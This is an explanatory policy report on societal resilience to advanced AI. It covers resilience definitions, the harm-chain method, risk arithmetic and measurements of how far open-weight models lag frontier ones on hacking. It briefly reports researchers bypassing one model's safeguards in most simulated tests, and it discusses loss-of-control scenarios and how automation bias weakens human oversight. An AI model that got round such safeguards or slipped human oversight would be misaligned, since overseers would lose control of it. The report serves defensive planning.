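# Societal Resilience and Adaptation to Widely Diffused Advanced AI

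## What resilience to AI means

Societal resilience to advanced AI is a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm that such systems cause or help people cause. Advanced AI means systems that approach or exceed human ability at many demanding tasks. Resilience matters because AI capabilities spread. A few well-funded developers usually reach a new capability first, but then costs fall, other developers catch up, and people whom nobody has vetted gain access. Governments and companies can slow this by restricting models, and some do. Resilience planners assume that some of the spread will happen anyway, and try to prepare hospitals, utilities, banks and public agencies in advance.

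In a hypothetical attack, a criminal group with little technical skill uses an AI system to find a flaw in the remote-login software of a mid-sized hospital. The group enters the network at night, encrypts the patient records and demands payment. By morning, doctors cannot see test results or prescriptions, ambulances are taking patients to other towns, and surgeons have postponed non-urgent operations.

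The hospital could have prevented the attack by requiring a second proof of identity at login, or by finding and patching the flaw itself. It could also have limited the damage. If its engineers had divided the network into sealed segments, the group might have locked the billing office but left intensive care running, and nurses who had practised with paper charts would have kept giving the right drugs. If the hospital holds copies of its records on storage with no network connection, it can recover without paying a ransom. A hospital may do well at prevention, limiting damage or recovery and badly at the other two. If it spends its whole budget on prevention, it will be unprepared when an attack succeeds.

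Criminals locked hospital computers before they had AI to help them, but AI lets more people do it. Research in this field therefore often discusses diffusion, the spread of an AI capability to more users and developers over time. Diffusion is hard to reverse when it happens through open-weight models, whose trained parameters ("weights") anyone can download, run and modify. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, point out that a hosting site can take down its copy of such a model, but nobody can recall the copies that people have already stored. Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards much more easily than those of a model that stays on its developer's servers.

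Adaptation means changing society to reduce the harm from an AI capability, taking its existence and spread as given. A hospital adapts, for example, when it segments its network. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) contrasts adaptation with capability-modifying interventions, which change which AI capabilities developers build or who can use them, as when a company withholds a model. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a shorter essay by one of the same writers, compares the two approaches to climate policy, where governments cut emissions and also build flood defences for the warming they fail to prevent.

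### What ecologists meant by the word

Much of the present use of "resilience" comes from ecology. Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, distinguished two properties that his colleagues had tended to treat as one. He defined stability as a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. A system is more stable the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates. He defined resilience as the ability to absorb change and keep the same relationships among the system's parts. A system can have a great deal of one and very little of the other.

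His example of resilience without stability is the spruce and fir forest of eastern Canada. The spruce budworm, an insect that is extremely rare in most years, had broken out there six times since the early 1700s, each time destroying the balsam fir in mature stands. Between outbreaks, the fir tends to crowd out the spruce and birch. The outbreaks cut the fir back, and these violent swings keep all three kinds of tree in the forest.

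In Lake Michigan, by contrast, boats caught around six million pounds of trout a year from 1898 to 1940, with ups and downs but no obvious sign of trouble. Catches then rose for four years and collapsed, and by the 1950s the trout were nearly extinct. The likely trigger was the sea lamprey, a predatory fish that had spread through the Great Lakes after the Welland Canal was built. Lampreys were still few at the time, but the fishery was probably already taking as much as the stock could bear, so a small extra loss was enough to cause the collapse. Holling argued that something else would have caused it if the lamprey had not.

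He pictured such a system as a bowl with a gap cut into its side, with the system's state moving around inside like a marble. Stability is how strongly the bowl pulls the marble back to the bottom. Resilience depends on how much room there is inside and how high the lowest point of the gap is above the bottom. A marble that rolls out through the gap does not roll back by itself. For example, when fishing of herring and whitefish eased in other parts of the Great Lakes, the stocks stayed low.

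In the ecological sense, the hospital's resilience is the size of the attack it could suffer and still be the same sort of institution afterwards. It could have a terrible month without changing in this way. But if senior nurses leave, the insurer withdraws and the emergency department never reopens, it has become a different sort of institution, however quickly technicians restored the servers.

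Harmful things can also be resilient in this sense. Holling remarked that people had easily driven lake fish to extinction but found it extremely difficult to eradicate crop pests, because pests live scattered over many places and move between them. Widely copied open-weight models are persistent in a somewhat similar way, and the groups that misuse them may be too.

### The resilience triangle

Engineers usually deal with things that have one normal state, such as a bridge or a water main, and many of them define resilience as how quickly the thing returns to that state. Holling called a similar property stability. Gunderson (2000) noted that even the ecological literature had come to define resilience in two different ways.

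In 2003 a group of earthquake engineers turned the speed of return into a quantity. Let Q(t) be the level of service at time t, as a percentage of normal. A shock at time t₀ knocks it down, and repairs bring it back to 100 at time t₁. The loss is the missing service, summed over the recovery time:

**Loss = ∫ [100 − Q(t)] dt, from t₀ to t₁**

If service drops at once and climbs back in a straight line, the missing area on a graph is a triangle, and the measure became known as the resilience triangle. If the hospital's service falls to 40% of normal and recovers evenly over 10 days, the triangle is 60 percentage points deep and 10 days wide. Its area is ½ × 60 × 10 = 300, or three days of full service. Halving the drop, so that service falls only to 70%, cuts the loss to a day and a half, and so does halving the recovery time to five days. A manager can therefore compare drills with paper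 charts, which reduce the drop, with a faster backup system, which shortens the recovery. If each would halve the loss, the cheaper one is the better buy.

The calculation assumes an even recovery, which may not happen in a real incident. If service stays at 40% for eight days while technicians hunt for the intruder, then recovers over the next two, the hospital loses 5.4 days of service in the same ten-day period. The formula also gives every lost unit of service equal weight. A 10-point drop that recovers evenly over 60 days also amounts to three lost days. A hospital can absorb that by postponing knee operations, but a 60-point drop can affect heart attack treatment, which cannot wait. Anyone who uses the measure for an essential service therefore also needs to know the level of service below which people start to die.

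The triangle also describes only a single shock. This limit matters more for AI than for earthquakes, because the diffusion of AI mainly affects how many shocks arrive. With one successful attack a year, the hypothetical hospital loses three days, but with six it loses eighteen and spends two months of the year in some stage of recovery.

### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability, capacity

The same storm can destroy one town and barely disrupt the next, and disaster researchers define their terms to account for that difference. A United Nations working group on terminology, whose recommendations the UN General Assembly (2017) endorsed, defined disaster risk as the potential loss over a given period, as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity.

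A hazard is any event or activity that could cause harm, in this case the attack. *Understanding disaster risk*, a page on PreventionWeb, the UN's disaster-risk site, defines exposure as the situation of people, infrastructure and other assets in hazard-prone areas. For the hospital, the nearest equivalent to being in a hazard-prone area is having systems that a stranger can reach from the internet.

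Disaster researchers and computer security specialists use the word "vulnerability" differently. For disaster researchers it is how readily exposed people and assets suffer damage. PreventionWeb (2015), in the UN's global assessment of disaster risk for that year, attributes it to socially constructed factors that leave conditions unsafe. In the hospital, those might include a budget too small to replace old software and a night shift with no computer staff. In computer security, a vulnerability is a specific flaw that an attacker could exploit, which is also how Bengio and colleagues define it. From here on, "a vulnerability" means such a flaw, and "vulnerability" without the article means the wider susceptibility. Patching the hospital's software removes the flaw but does not fix the budget that left it in place for two years.

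The United Nations group defines coping capacity as the ability of people, organisations and systems, "using available skills and resources", to manage adverse conditions. Coping therefore depends on what a hospital already has when an attack happens. Adaptive capacity, a term common in climate research, is the ability to change existing arrangements before the next event. A hospital that relies on goodwill and overtime to get through every attack has plenty of coping capacity but perhaps no adaptive capacity.

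The scheme shows where policies act. Restrictions on AI models reduce the hazard. Most adaptation reduces exposure and vulnerability or increases capacity, though criminal penalties for misuse also affect the hazard. Disaster thinking carries over badly in one respect, because attackers, unlike floods, look for the weakest target. Strengthening one hospital's defenses may simply send them to another, leaving the country no safer overall.

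### Where the meanings conflict

Measuring recovery by speed encourages people to restore the old system, even though that system failed. Disaster planners call the alternative "build back better", which the United Nations group defines as using recovery and reconstruction to increase resilience.

Suppose the hospital can either restore its old system in 10 days with the flaw still in it, or fix the flaw first and take 14 days. By the triangle, it loses 3 days of service if it restores the old system and 4.2 if it fixes the flaw first. But if a second group breaks in through the unfixed flaw, the hospital loses another 3 days. Fixing the flaw first is therefore better when the chance of a second break-in is above 40%, since 0.4 × 3 days equals the 1.2-day difference. This assumes that the fix works and that at most one more break-in could happen. Diffusion raises the chance of a second break-in,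 because each new holder of the capability could find the flaw, so the case for slower, more thorough recovery gets stronger as attack tools get cheaper.

Efficiency and redundancy also conflict. Holling warned that managing a fishery for the largest steady catch may make the system more stable but less resilient, and the catch figures may not show the loss. Similarly, a hospital with one software supplier, no idle servers and every bed full looks well run but may be less able to cope with an attack. Spare capacity looks like waste in every year without an attack, and a manager judged on cost per patient has good reason to cut it.

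Connection poses a similar problem. In an experiment that Holling cites, predatory mites lived in small enclosures with the mites they ate. When the mites could move freely, the two populations fluctuated more and more widely. When the experimenters added barriers to slow movement, the predators and prey continued to coexist. Engineers segment computer networks for much the same reason, but this makes the networks less convenient to use, because the links that can spread malware between hospital wards also carry X-ray images.

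A backup helps only if whatever disables the original does not also disable the backup. Bernardi and colleagues list backup power for hospitals among the remedies for attacks on infrastructure, and it helps because the generator does not depend on the grid. A backup copy of patient records on the same network, however, would be encrypted along with the originals in a ransomware attack. An institution's recovery can also depend on systems outside it. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, airports resumed work fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because damaged road and rail links kept airline staff at home. Bengio and colleagues use this case to show how weakness in one sector undermines recovery in another.

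### The definition, and who else uses the word

From here on, resilience means the ability of a society's systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms. The wording comes from Bengio and colleagues, who group measures under the same four verbs. Their examples for AI-enabled cyberattacks fit the hospital closely, and each verb corresponds to a change in the triangle.

| Function | In the invented hospital | Effect on lost service |
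|---|---|---|
| Resist | A second proof of identity at login; regular searches for flaws | Fewer attacks succeed |
| Absorb | Sealed network segments; automatic shutdown of infected machines; backup systems for critical work | A smaller drop |
| Recover | Rebuilding from copies held off the network | A shorter recovery |
| Adapt | Incident reports to a qualified body; incentives for better security | Fewer or smaller losses next time |

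These measures are reasonable but unproven. Bengio and colleagues drew their examples from incidents that did not involve AI, and found little concrete evidence about how well most such measures work when AI is involved.

Other definitions differ in what they include. The UN's wording, which SADC's *Key concepts* (a list from the Southern African Development Community) gives in full, adds the verbs "accommodate" and "transform", and also speaks of preserving and restoring "essential basic structures and functions". It can cover both change and restoration because only what is essential has to be restored. The hospital must get emergency care back, but it need not get back the login software. The *International AI Safety Report*'s own glossary leaves out "resist", which would matter to an auditor because money for preventing break-ins would not count as spending on resilience.

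Bernardi and colleagues instead define resilience as the capacity to adapt, which they acknowledge is one standard meaning among others. In their definition, a society is resilient if it can keep identifying risks from AI, choosing responses, putting them in place and checking whether they worked. They use adaptation to cover everything from deterring misuse to repairing its effects, whereas Bengio and colleagues treat it as only one of four parts of resilience. A hospital with excellent backups but nobody watching for new threats is resilient to last year's attack under Bengio and colleagues' definition, but hardly resilient at all under Bernardi and colleagues' definition. The rest of this report uses adaptation in Bernardi and colleagues' broad sense and resilience in Bengio and colleagues' four-part sense. Developing indicators that someone can check for either one is a separate problem.

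A third usage comes from the software industry. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026), an article for the trade site ITPro, gathered views from more than 50 experts, who did not entirely agree. Backup teams took "AI resilience" to mean restoring a system after an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) had corrupted or deleted something. Security teams took it to mean treating each agent as a new kind of identity, and governance teams took it to mean proof for regulators. Online searches for the phrase in the UK had risen 4,500% in a year. The term is also used to describe large funding commitments. Woollaston describes a $25 billion commitment by the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, as one to "societal resilience in the age of AI", while Bengio and colleagues describe the pledge as going to causes that include technical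 solutions to AI resilience. Neither description makes clear whether a hospital, for example, would receive any of the money.

The industry mostly uses "resilience" to mean the dependability of a product, for which there are older terms. Bengio and colleagues define an AI system's reliability as consistently performing its intended function under the conditions it was designed for, and its robustness as behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances, including when someone tries to make it misbehave. Resilience to AI is a property of the society around the product. The hypothetical hospital may need it even if it owns no AI, and the criminals' tool may be perfectly reliable.

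The reliability of an AI product affects resilience when the product becomes part of an essential service. If a hospital uses an AI system to sort emergency patients, an outage of that system is itself a shock, and the hospital can absorb it only if staff can still sort patients themselves. Reliability can then work against resilience. Nurses stay in practice if the tool fails every week, but after three years without a fault, nobody on the ward may remember how to manage without it, and the service will deteriorate more when the tool fails.

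## Finding the points where society can reduce harm

A grid operator who accepts that dangerous AI capabilities will spread still has to decide what to change. To find the options, Bernardi and colleagues suggest tracing the steps by which an AI capability leads to harm, then asking who could interrupt the process at each step.

Their chain starts with development, when someone builds the capability, followed by diffusion, when it reaches users. The third stage is use, meaning any use that could cause harm, including by accident. Initial harm is the first bad event that results, and impact is the further damage that follows. In their example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write personalised fraudulent emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs when the criminal gets into the company's files. The impact follows if a foreign state buys the files, learns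 a weapon's weaknesses and kills people as a result.

Capability-modifying interventions, such as withholding a model, act on development and diffusion. Adaptation acts on the other three steps:

- **Avoidance** makes harmful use harder or more costly for the user. The manufacturer can keep staff contact details private, and the state can threaten prison. Courts punish people after the fact, but the threat works beforehand, so Bernardi and colleagues count it here.
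- **Defence** lowers the chance that harmful use succeeds, for example through staff training or limits on who can open sensitive files.
- **Remedy** reduces the damage after the initial harm. The manufacturer could keep some false documents on its servers, so that a buyer would not know which designs to trust.

### A power grid and an election

The table follows one in Bernardi and colleagues' paper, with their case of attacks on critical infrastructure narrowed to a power grid.

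| Point in the chain | Attack on a power grid | Election manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Use | A terrorist group uses AI to find and exploit software flaws | Someone generates fake recordings of a candidate |
| Avoidance | International agreements on prosecution; better detection of intruders | Criminal penalties; proof that account holders are human |
| Initial harm | The grid goes down or equipment breaks | Voters believe false things about the election |
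| Defence | AI tools that find and patch flaws; networks for sharing warnings | Public awareness campaigns; records of where a picture came from; tools that detect AI content |
| Impact | Deaths and economic damage | A result that departs from what voters wanted; instability |
| Remedy | Backup power; rehearsed restarts; compensation | Open investigations; in extreme cases, a new vote |

States have cut the power in Ukrainian cities without AI. AI could let small groups do the same, and such groups may fear retaliation less than states do. Threats of punishment would then deter less, and grid operators would have to rely more on defending the grid and remedying the harm from blackouts. Remedies include compensation, which spreads the cost of a blackout, and backup power, which a patient on a ventilator needs within minutes.

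Remedy is harder to use for elections. Bernardi and colleagues cite reruns of votes in Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia as precedents, though not as cases of AI manipulation. A grid operator knows when the power is off, but nobody can directly observe how many people changed their vote because of a fake recording, so a court would seldom have strong enough evidence to order a new election.

Generated media can also cause harm without fooling anyone. Once people believe they cannot tell real recordings from generated ones, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. An awareness campaign might make this worse if it teaches people to distrust everything, a side effect that planners can easily miss if they follow one causal chain at a time. Records of a picture's origin avoid that problem because they help people confirm what is real.

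### Handing decisions to AI

The hardest of the paper's three examples involves no attacker and no intent to harm. Companies, ministries and armed forces give more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems seem cheaper or better. Bernardi and colleagues place the initial harm at the point where AI makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale and people can no longer oversee them effectively. The impact ranges from bad decisions to society losing control altogether.

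Avoidance fits this case fairly well. Regulators could keep AI out of certain roles until developers show that it is trustworthy, much as they require trials for new medicines. Defence is weaker. It includes human approval of important decisions, which a 2023 US Senate bill proposed for launching nuclear weapons. But people tend to rely on automated systems without checking them enough (automation bias), so an official who approves 200 recommendations a day may provide little real oversight. Auditors could check the decisions instead, but Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI work may become so hard to follow that people turn to AI auditors.

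The paper suggests that agencies could remedy harm by removing harmful AI systems from critical roles. That could work for a bank's lending system. It could not work in the extreme case of a loss of control scenario, which the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as one with "no clear path to regaining control".

The chain also needs an event, and this kind of harm may not have one. A blackout starts at a particular minute, but an institution may hand over its decisions to AI through dozens of small changes, each of them sensible. The method therefore works better for a single institution than for a whole society. For example, a ministry could decide in advance that the harm has occurred once none of its staff can settle a case without the system, and test for this every year.

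### Multiplying the three effects

Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year to break into a country's utilities, 10% succeed, and each success costs 5 million. The expected loss, meaning the average over many such years, is:

**100 × 0.10 × 5 million = 50 million**

Avoidance lowers the number of attempts, defence the success rate and remedy the cost of each success. If each of them cuts its own number by 30%, the loss falls to about a third:

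**70 × 0.07 × 3.5 million = 17.15 million**

To get the same result from defence alone, the utilities would have to cut the success rate by 66%. Three moderate efforts may be easier than one extreme one. Each measure would save 15 million by itself, but together they would save about 33 million, not 45 million. If three agencies each claim 15 million in their budget requests, they are counting some of the savings twice.

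Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use much the same arithmetic in nine models of cyberattacks. They split attempts into the number of attackers and how often each one attacks. This is useful because arresting a gang affects the first number and making each attack slower affects the second. Nine security experts estimated how AI would change these numbers in one scenario, and language models simulating experts made the estimates for the rest. The AI systems of the time raised the total risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single factor explained the increase. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, partly because they did not model how defenders would react.

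They also warn that a few very large losses may dominate the total. In the utilities example, the ten successes might be nine that cost 1 million each and one that costs 41 million, which still averages 5 million. But a remedy that cuts the cost of small incidents by 30% and does nothing for the large one would save only 2.7 million, instead of the 15 million saved by a 30% cut across all ten.

### When attackers try more often

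The multiplication assumes that changing one number leaves the others alone, but attackers may respond to a lower success rate by trying more often. Suppose they want ten successes a year, and defence has cut their success rate to 7%. They now need 143 attempts. With remedy still in place, the loss is 143 × 0.07 × 3.5 million, or about 35 million. The extra attempts have cancelled the savings from avoidance and defence, leaving only those from remedy. If the attackers continue until they have done as much damage as before, they need 204 attempts, and the loss returns to 50 million. AI makes this response more plausible because it can make each attempt cheaper.

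Defences that lower the success rate of attacks may also reduce the number of attempts, because some attackers will quit if they succeed too rarely for the work to be worthwhile.

The US Department of Homeland Security assessed terrorism risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) points out that the threat from intelligent attackers changes whenever defenders act. Analysts who ignore this will overstate the value of a defence if attackers switch targets, and understate it if the defence deters them. The Council thought the formula suitable for breaking a risk into parts, but found that the department's methods were not yet adequate for making decisions, except about natural disasters.

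Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, recommends that defenders predict the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing one, which can change how the defences rank. If attackers keep trying until they succeed ten times, cutting their success rate by 30% saves the utilities nothing, while cutting the utilities' loss from each successful attack by 30% still saves 15 million.

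Recent figures on ransomware attacks, like the one on the hypothetical hospital, are consistent with attackers making up for lower returns with more attacks. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports data from the research company Chainalysis showing that claimed attacks rose by 50% in 2025, while the share of victims who paid fell to 28%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* gives the 2024 share as 63%. Total payments fell by only 8%, to $820 million, and Chainalysis expects to trace more. New gangs or cheaper tools could also have caused the extra attacks, so the figures don't prove that refusing to pay did. Refusing to pay also deprives gangs of income, but a hospital that refuses still loses days of service.

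### Keeping the answers up to date

Because the threats change, society has to keep repeating the cycle of assessment, choice and measurement. Bernardi and colleagues base their definition of resilience on this cycle.

Assessing risks is mainly the job of AI companies, outside evaluators and researchers, supported by government funding and access rules. They need to know who is planning large training runs, what a model can do before its release, where people use it afterwards, and what incidents have occurred. Early information gives society time to prepare. For example, two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work on hardening infrastructure in anticipation of AI tools that find software flaws. Assessment fails if evaluators cannot access the models. In 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute reportedly lacked access to frontier models before release, and companies released some that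 no public body had tested. Assessment can also fail after an incident, because a utility may find malicious code on its network without learning whether an AI system wrote it.

Researchers and the organisations that would have to act need to assess possible responses. They can use modelling, controlled trials or natural experiments to estimate what each measure costs, how much harm it prevents and how much it hinders legitimate users. Sometimes they will have to invent the response, as car makers did with airbags. The evidence will be weakest for the worst cases, because a country cannot run a controlled trial of its recovery from a nationwide blackout the way a company can test anti-phishing training on half its staff. Results may also not transfer between settings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) notes that language, geography and income all affect how well such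 measures work.

Governments and the operators of essential services are responsible for putting measures in place, and they need figures from before and after to judge whether the measures work. Even with those figures, a year without attacks may mean that a defence worked or that nobody tried to attack. What operators learn then goes into the next assessment of risks. This cycle helps only if it finishes before the capability spreads widely, and falling costs shorten the time available. Societies took decades to act on the dangers of smoking, and Bernardi and colleagues expect similar trouble with AI where people do not share an understanding of the risk, where the responsible institution lacks money or skills, or where countries fail to coordinate. A slow response can also allow permanent damage.

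The cycle describes what a society should do. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators of whether a society is able to do it.

### Options without a ranking

Bernardi and colleagues present the method as an aid to brainstorming and make no claims about the merits of the measures they list. Their election example lists rerunning a vote alongside an open investigation, with no information on the cost or effect of either. A planner who can afford only one measure needs estimates like those for the utilities, including a guess at how attackers will respond. The method is still useful for finding gaps, such as when an operator fills in the chain and finds six defences but no remedies.

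Some measures are hard to classify as either modifying capabilities or adapting to them. The paper lists staged release, in which a company makes a model available to gradually more people, both as a diffusion intervention and among its recommendations for implementing adaptation. Its definition of adaptation holds the spread of capabilities fixed, so staged release belongs with the measures that modify capabilities, although it gives society time to adapt. The loss-of-control example has the same problem, because its defences include research to make AI systems act as people wish, and that research changes the systems themselves.

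The overlap does little harm to someone generating ideas, but it matters more to an auditor. A government could count a company's staged release as progress on adaptation in a year when no utility or hospital had changed anything.

The four functions of resilience group the same measures differently, and their categories also overlap. Remedy covers both absorbing a shock and recovering from it, so a planner could list only repair plans under remedy and overlook measures that keep critical services running until repairs are done.

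### How far the climate comparison goes

In their comparison with climate policy, Bernardi and colleagues say that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. They cite an OECD page on the "USD 100 Billion Goal", the yearly sum that richer countries promised to mobilise for poorer ones. The 27% therefore probably describes that money rather than all climate spending, and it would be a poor guide to dividing an AI budget.

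The comparison helps explain why a society might both restrict AI and adapt to it, but it is less helpful for planning. Engineers who design a flood barrier have long records of past floods and tested statistical methods, even if a changing climate makes the records less reliable. Planners have almost no such record for rare deliberate attacks. Earthquakes may be a closer parallel. Scientists cannot predict when one will strike, so managers have concentrated on reducing vulnerability and increasing resilience, as the National Research Council notes.

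Adaptation to AI can also increase the hazard. Bengio and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that tools for detecting software flaws may help attackers as well as defenders. Air conditioning is a milder example from climate policy, since it protects people from heat but adds to warming where the electricity comes from fossil fuels. The extra warming from one city's air conditioners is small and spreads over the whole world, whereas attackers can use a flaw-finding tool leaked from a utility against that utility within days.

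## Estimating how long a dangerous capability stays in few hands

A utility that wants to fix its security flaws before attackers find them needs to know roughly how long it has. That depends on how quickly an AI capability spreads from the developers who reach it first to everyone else. Researchers have begun to measure this lag, and for recent models it is usually months.

### Why old capabilities get cheaper

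Developers create ("train") an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain diffusion through the cost of this training. Chip makers sell more calculations per dollar over time, and researchers find algorithms that need fewer calculations for the same result. A short formula combines the two:

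**p = fₐ(fₕ(i))**

Here, i is the money a developer spends, fₕ converts money into calculations, and fₐ converts calculations into the model's performance, p. As both conversions improve, reaching a given level of performance costs less, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

Training a model of any given ability gets cheaper over time, so smaller developers can eventually train models that only the richest could afford before. This is called the access effect. The richest developers gain from the same improvements, so they tend to stay ahead and be the first to encounter new capabilities, including dangerous ones. They have also spent more on training. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Yet two years after GPT-3, the company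 Mosaic claimed to have matched its performance for a tenth of the price.

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner uses this difference to separate two kinds of policy. One targets the frontier, meaning whichever systems are the most advanced at the time, and a government can look for those among the largest computing clusters. The other targets a fixed level of capability, such as enough skill to help a novice attack a power grid, which more people can afford every year. Toner compares the second kind to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of uranium. With AI, she writes, a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

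Some developers avoid most of the training cost through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a widespread belief that Chinese laboratories made great leaps this way, though several of them deny it. Others avoid the cost of training by using weights that a developer has published, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023, or by stealing weights that a developer meant to keep private. Secrecy slows diffusion. OpenAI published the details of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4.

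### From 100 million dollars to 1 million

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that cost $100 million to train. If the cost of matching it falls by a factor of r every year, a group with $1 million can train its own version after:

**years = log(100) ÷ log(r)**

| Yearly fall in cost (r) | Time to fall from $100 million to $1 million | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
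| 1.4-fold | 13 years | Better chips alone |
| 2.5-fold | 5.0 years | Better image-recognition algorithms alone |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | Slightly slower than Mosaic's claim about GPT-3 |
| 3.6-fold | 3.6 years | Better chips and algorithms together |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | Assumption |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years | Close to one fall in the price of using a model |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | Assumption |

The slower rates follow from figures that Pilz and colleagues collected. AI chips' performance per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, a 1.4-fold yearly gain. Image-recognition algorithms needed half as many calculations every nine months, a 2.5-fold yearly gain, and multiplying the two gives 3.6. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or about 3.8-fold a year. These rates agree well, but most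 of the figures are for image recognition, and Mosaic's tenfold saving is the company's own claim.

Prices for using a finished model can fall much faster. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, compares what different models cost on hacking tasks that the models solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from the US company Anthropic, cost $15.17 per task. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI released four months later, cost $6.12. At that pace, prices would fall 15-fold in a year. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, cost $0.28 per task, while a closed model released five months earlier cost $12.50, about 45 times as much.

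Estimates of how fast AI costs fall differ partly because people measure different things. A price includes the seller's profit margin, so it can fall just because a competitor accepts a smaller one. The first developer's costs may include failed experiments that later developers can skip, and later developers can also save money by distilling an existing model or starting from a published one. A planner who reads that "AI costs fall 60-fold a year" needs to know which cost is meant, who pays it, and for what task.

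If a group must train its own model, the utilities have four years at a 3-fold rate and barely one at a 60-fold rate. But if any well-funded developer matches the capability and publishes the weights, the group doesn't need to train a model, and the calculation gives only an upper limit on how long the utilities have.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls the gap between the most advanced models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer. During the buffer, defenders can prepare for what they know attackers will soon be able to do. She says it can start before anyone has built the capability, as soon as experts can clearly forecast it. OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun, and that work on protective measures should begin too.

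Toner would lengthen the buffer at both ends. Developers can delay its end by keeping their newest models private for a time, so that open equivalents follow months or years later. She supports this limited delay but argues against trying to restrict access indefinitely. Forecasters can bring the start forward, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Better forecasting doesn't limit legitimate users' access, but it adds usable time only if the people who control budgets will spend money on a threat that does not exist yet.

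Advanced AI hacking capabilities recently stayed in few hands for about five months. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without help. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, had concluded that models with similar abilities had arrived. Their example was Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, whose safeguards they could bypass in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu AI, so their criticism of its safeguards deserves some caution.

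### How far behind the open models are

The usual way to measure the lag is to take a newly released open-weight model, find the first closed model that scored as well, and count the days between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for major releases since May 2024, using one index of general ability to keep the scores comparable. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Amazon Ergo, an American model released on 1 December 2026, was 175 days behind.

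His most recent leader, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because a released model's lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The 64-day figure is the relevant one for estimating a buffer, since that is how long the closed developers had that level of ability to themselves. The 93-day figure shows how old the best openly available ability had become.

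Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measures the gap with its own index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability). In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January, up from its earlier estimate of three months. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025. The three- and four-month estimates are both far below Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites.

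General scores can be misleading about a particular danger, so AISI measured hacking separately. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging from those suited to a technically minded novice to those that usually require ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks, including one where the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older.

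AISI summarises these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the 32-step network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model released seven months earlier, which was not the best at hacking even then, so its lag there was longer than seven months. AISI regards the network tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It warns that its results don't cover other capabilities and don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview made. A health ministry preparing for AI-assisted biological attacks therefore cannot assume that the 4 to 7 month lag applies to them.

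Newer figures for hacking are at the long end of AISI's range. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scores as high on an Epoch AI index of hacking ability as closed models from six to seven months earlier.

Kimi K3, an earlier model in the Kimi series, shows how far a general score and a specific skill can diverge. It was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure. But in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it failed to take full control of its target on any of 41 browser flaws. The strongest closed models did so on an average of 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness.

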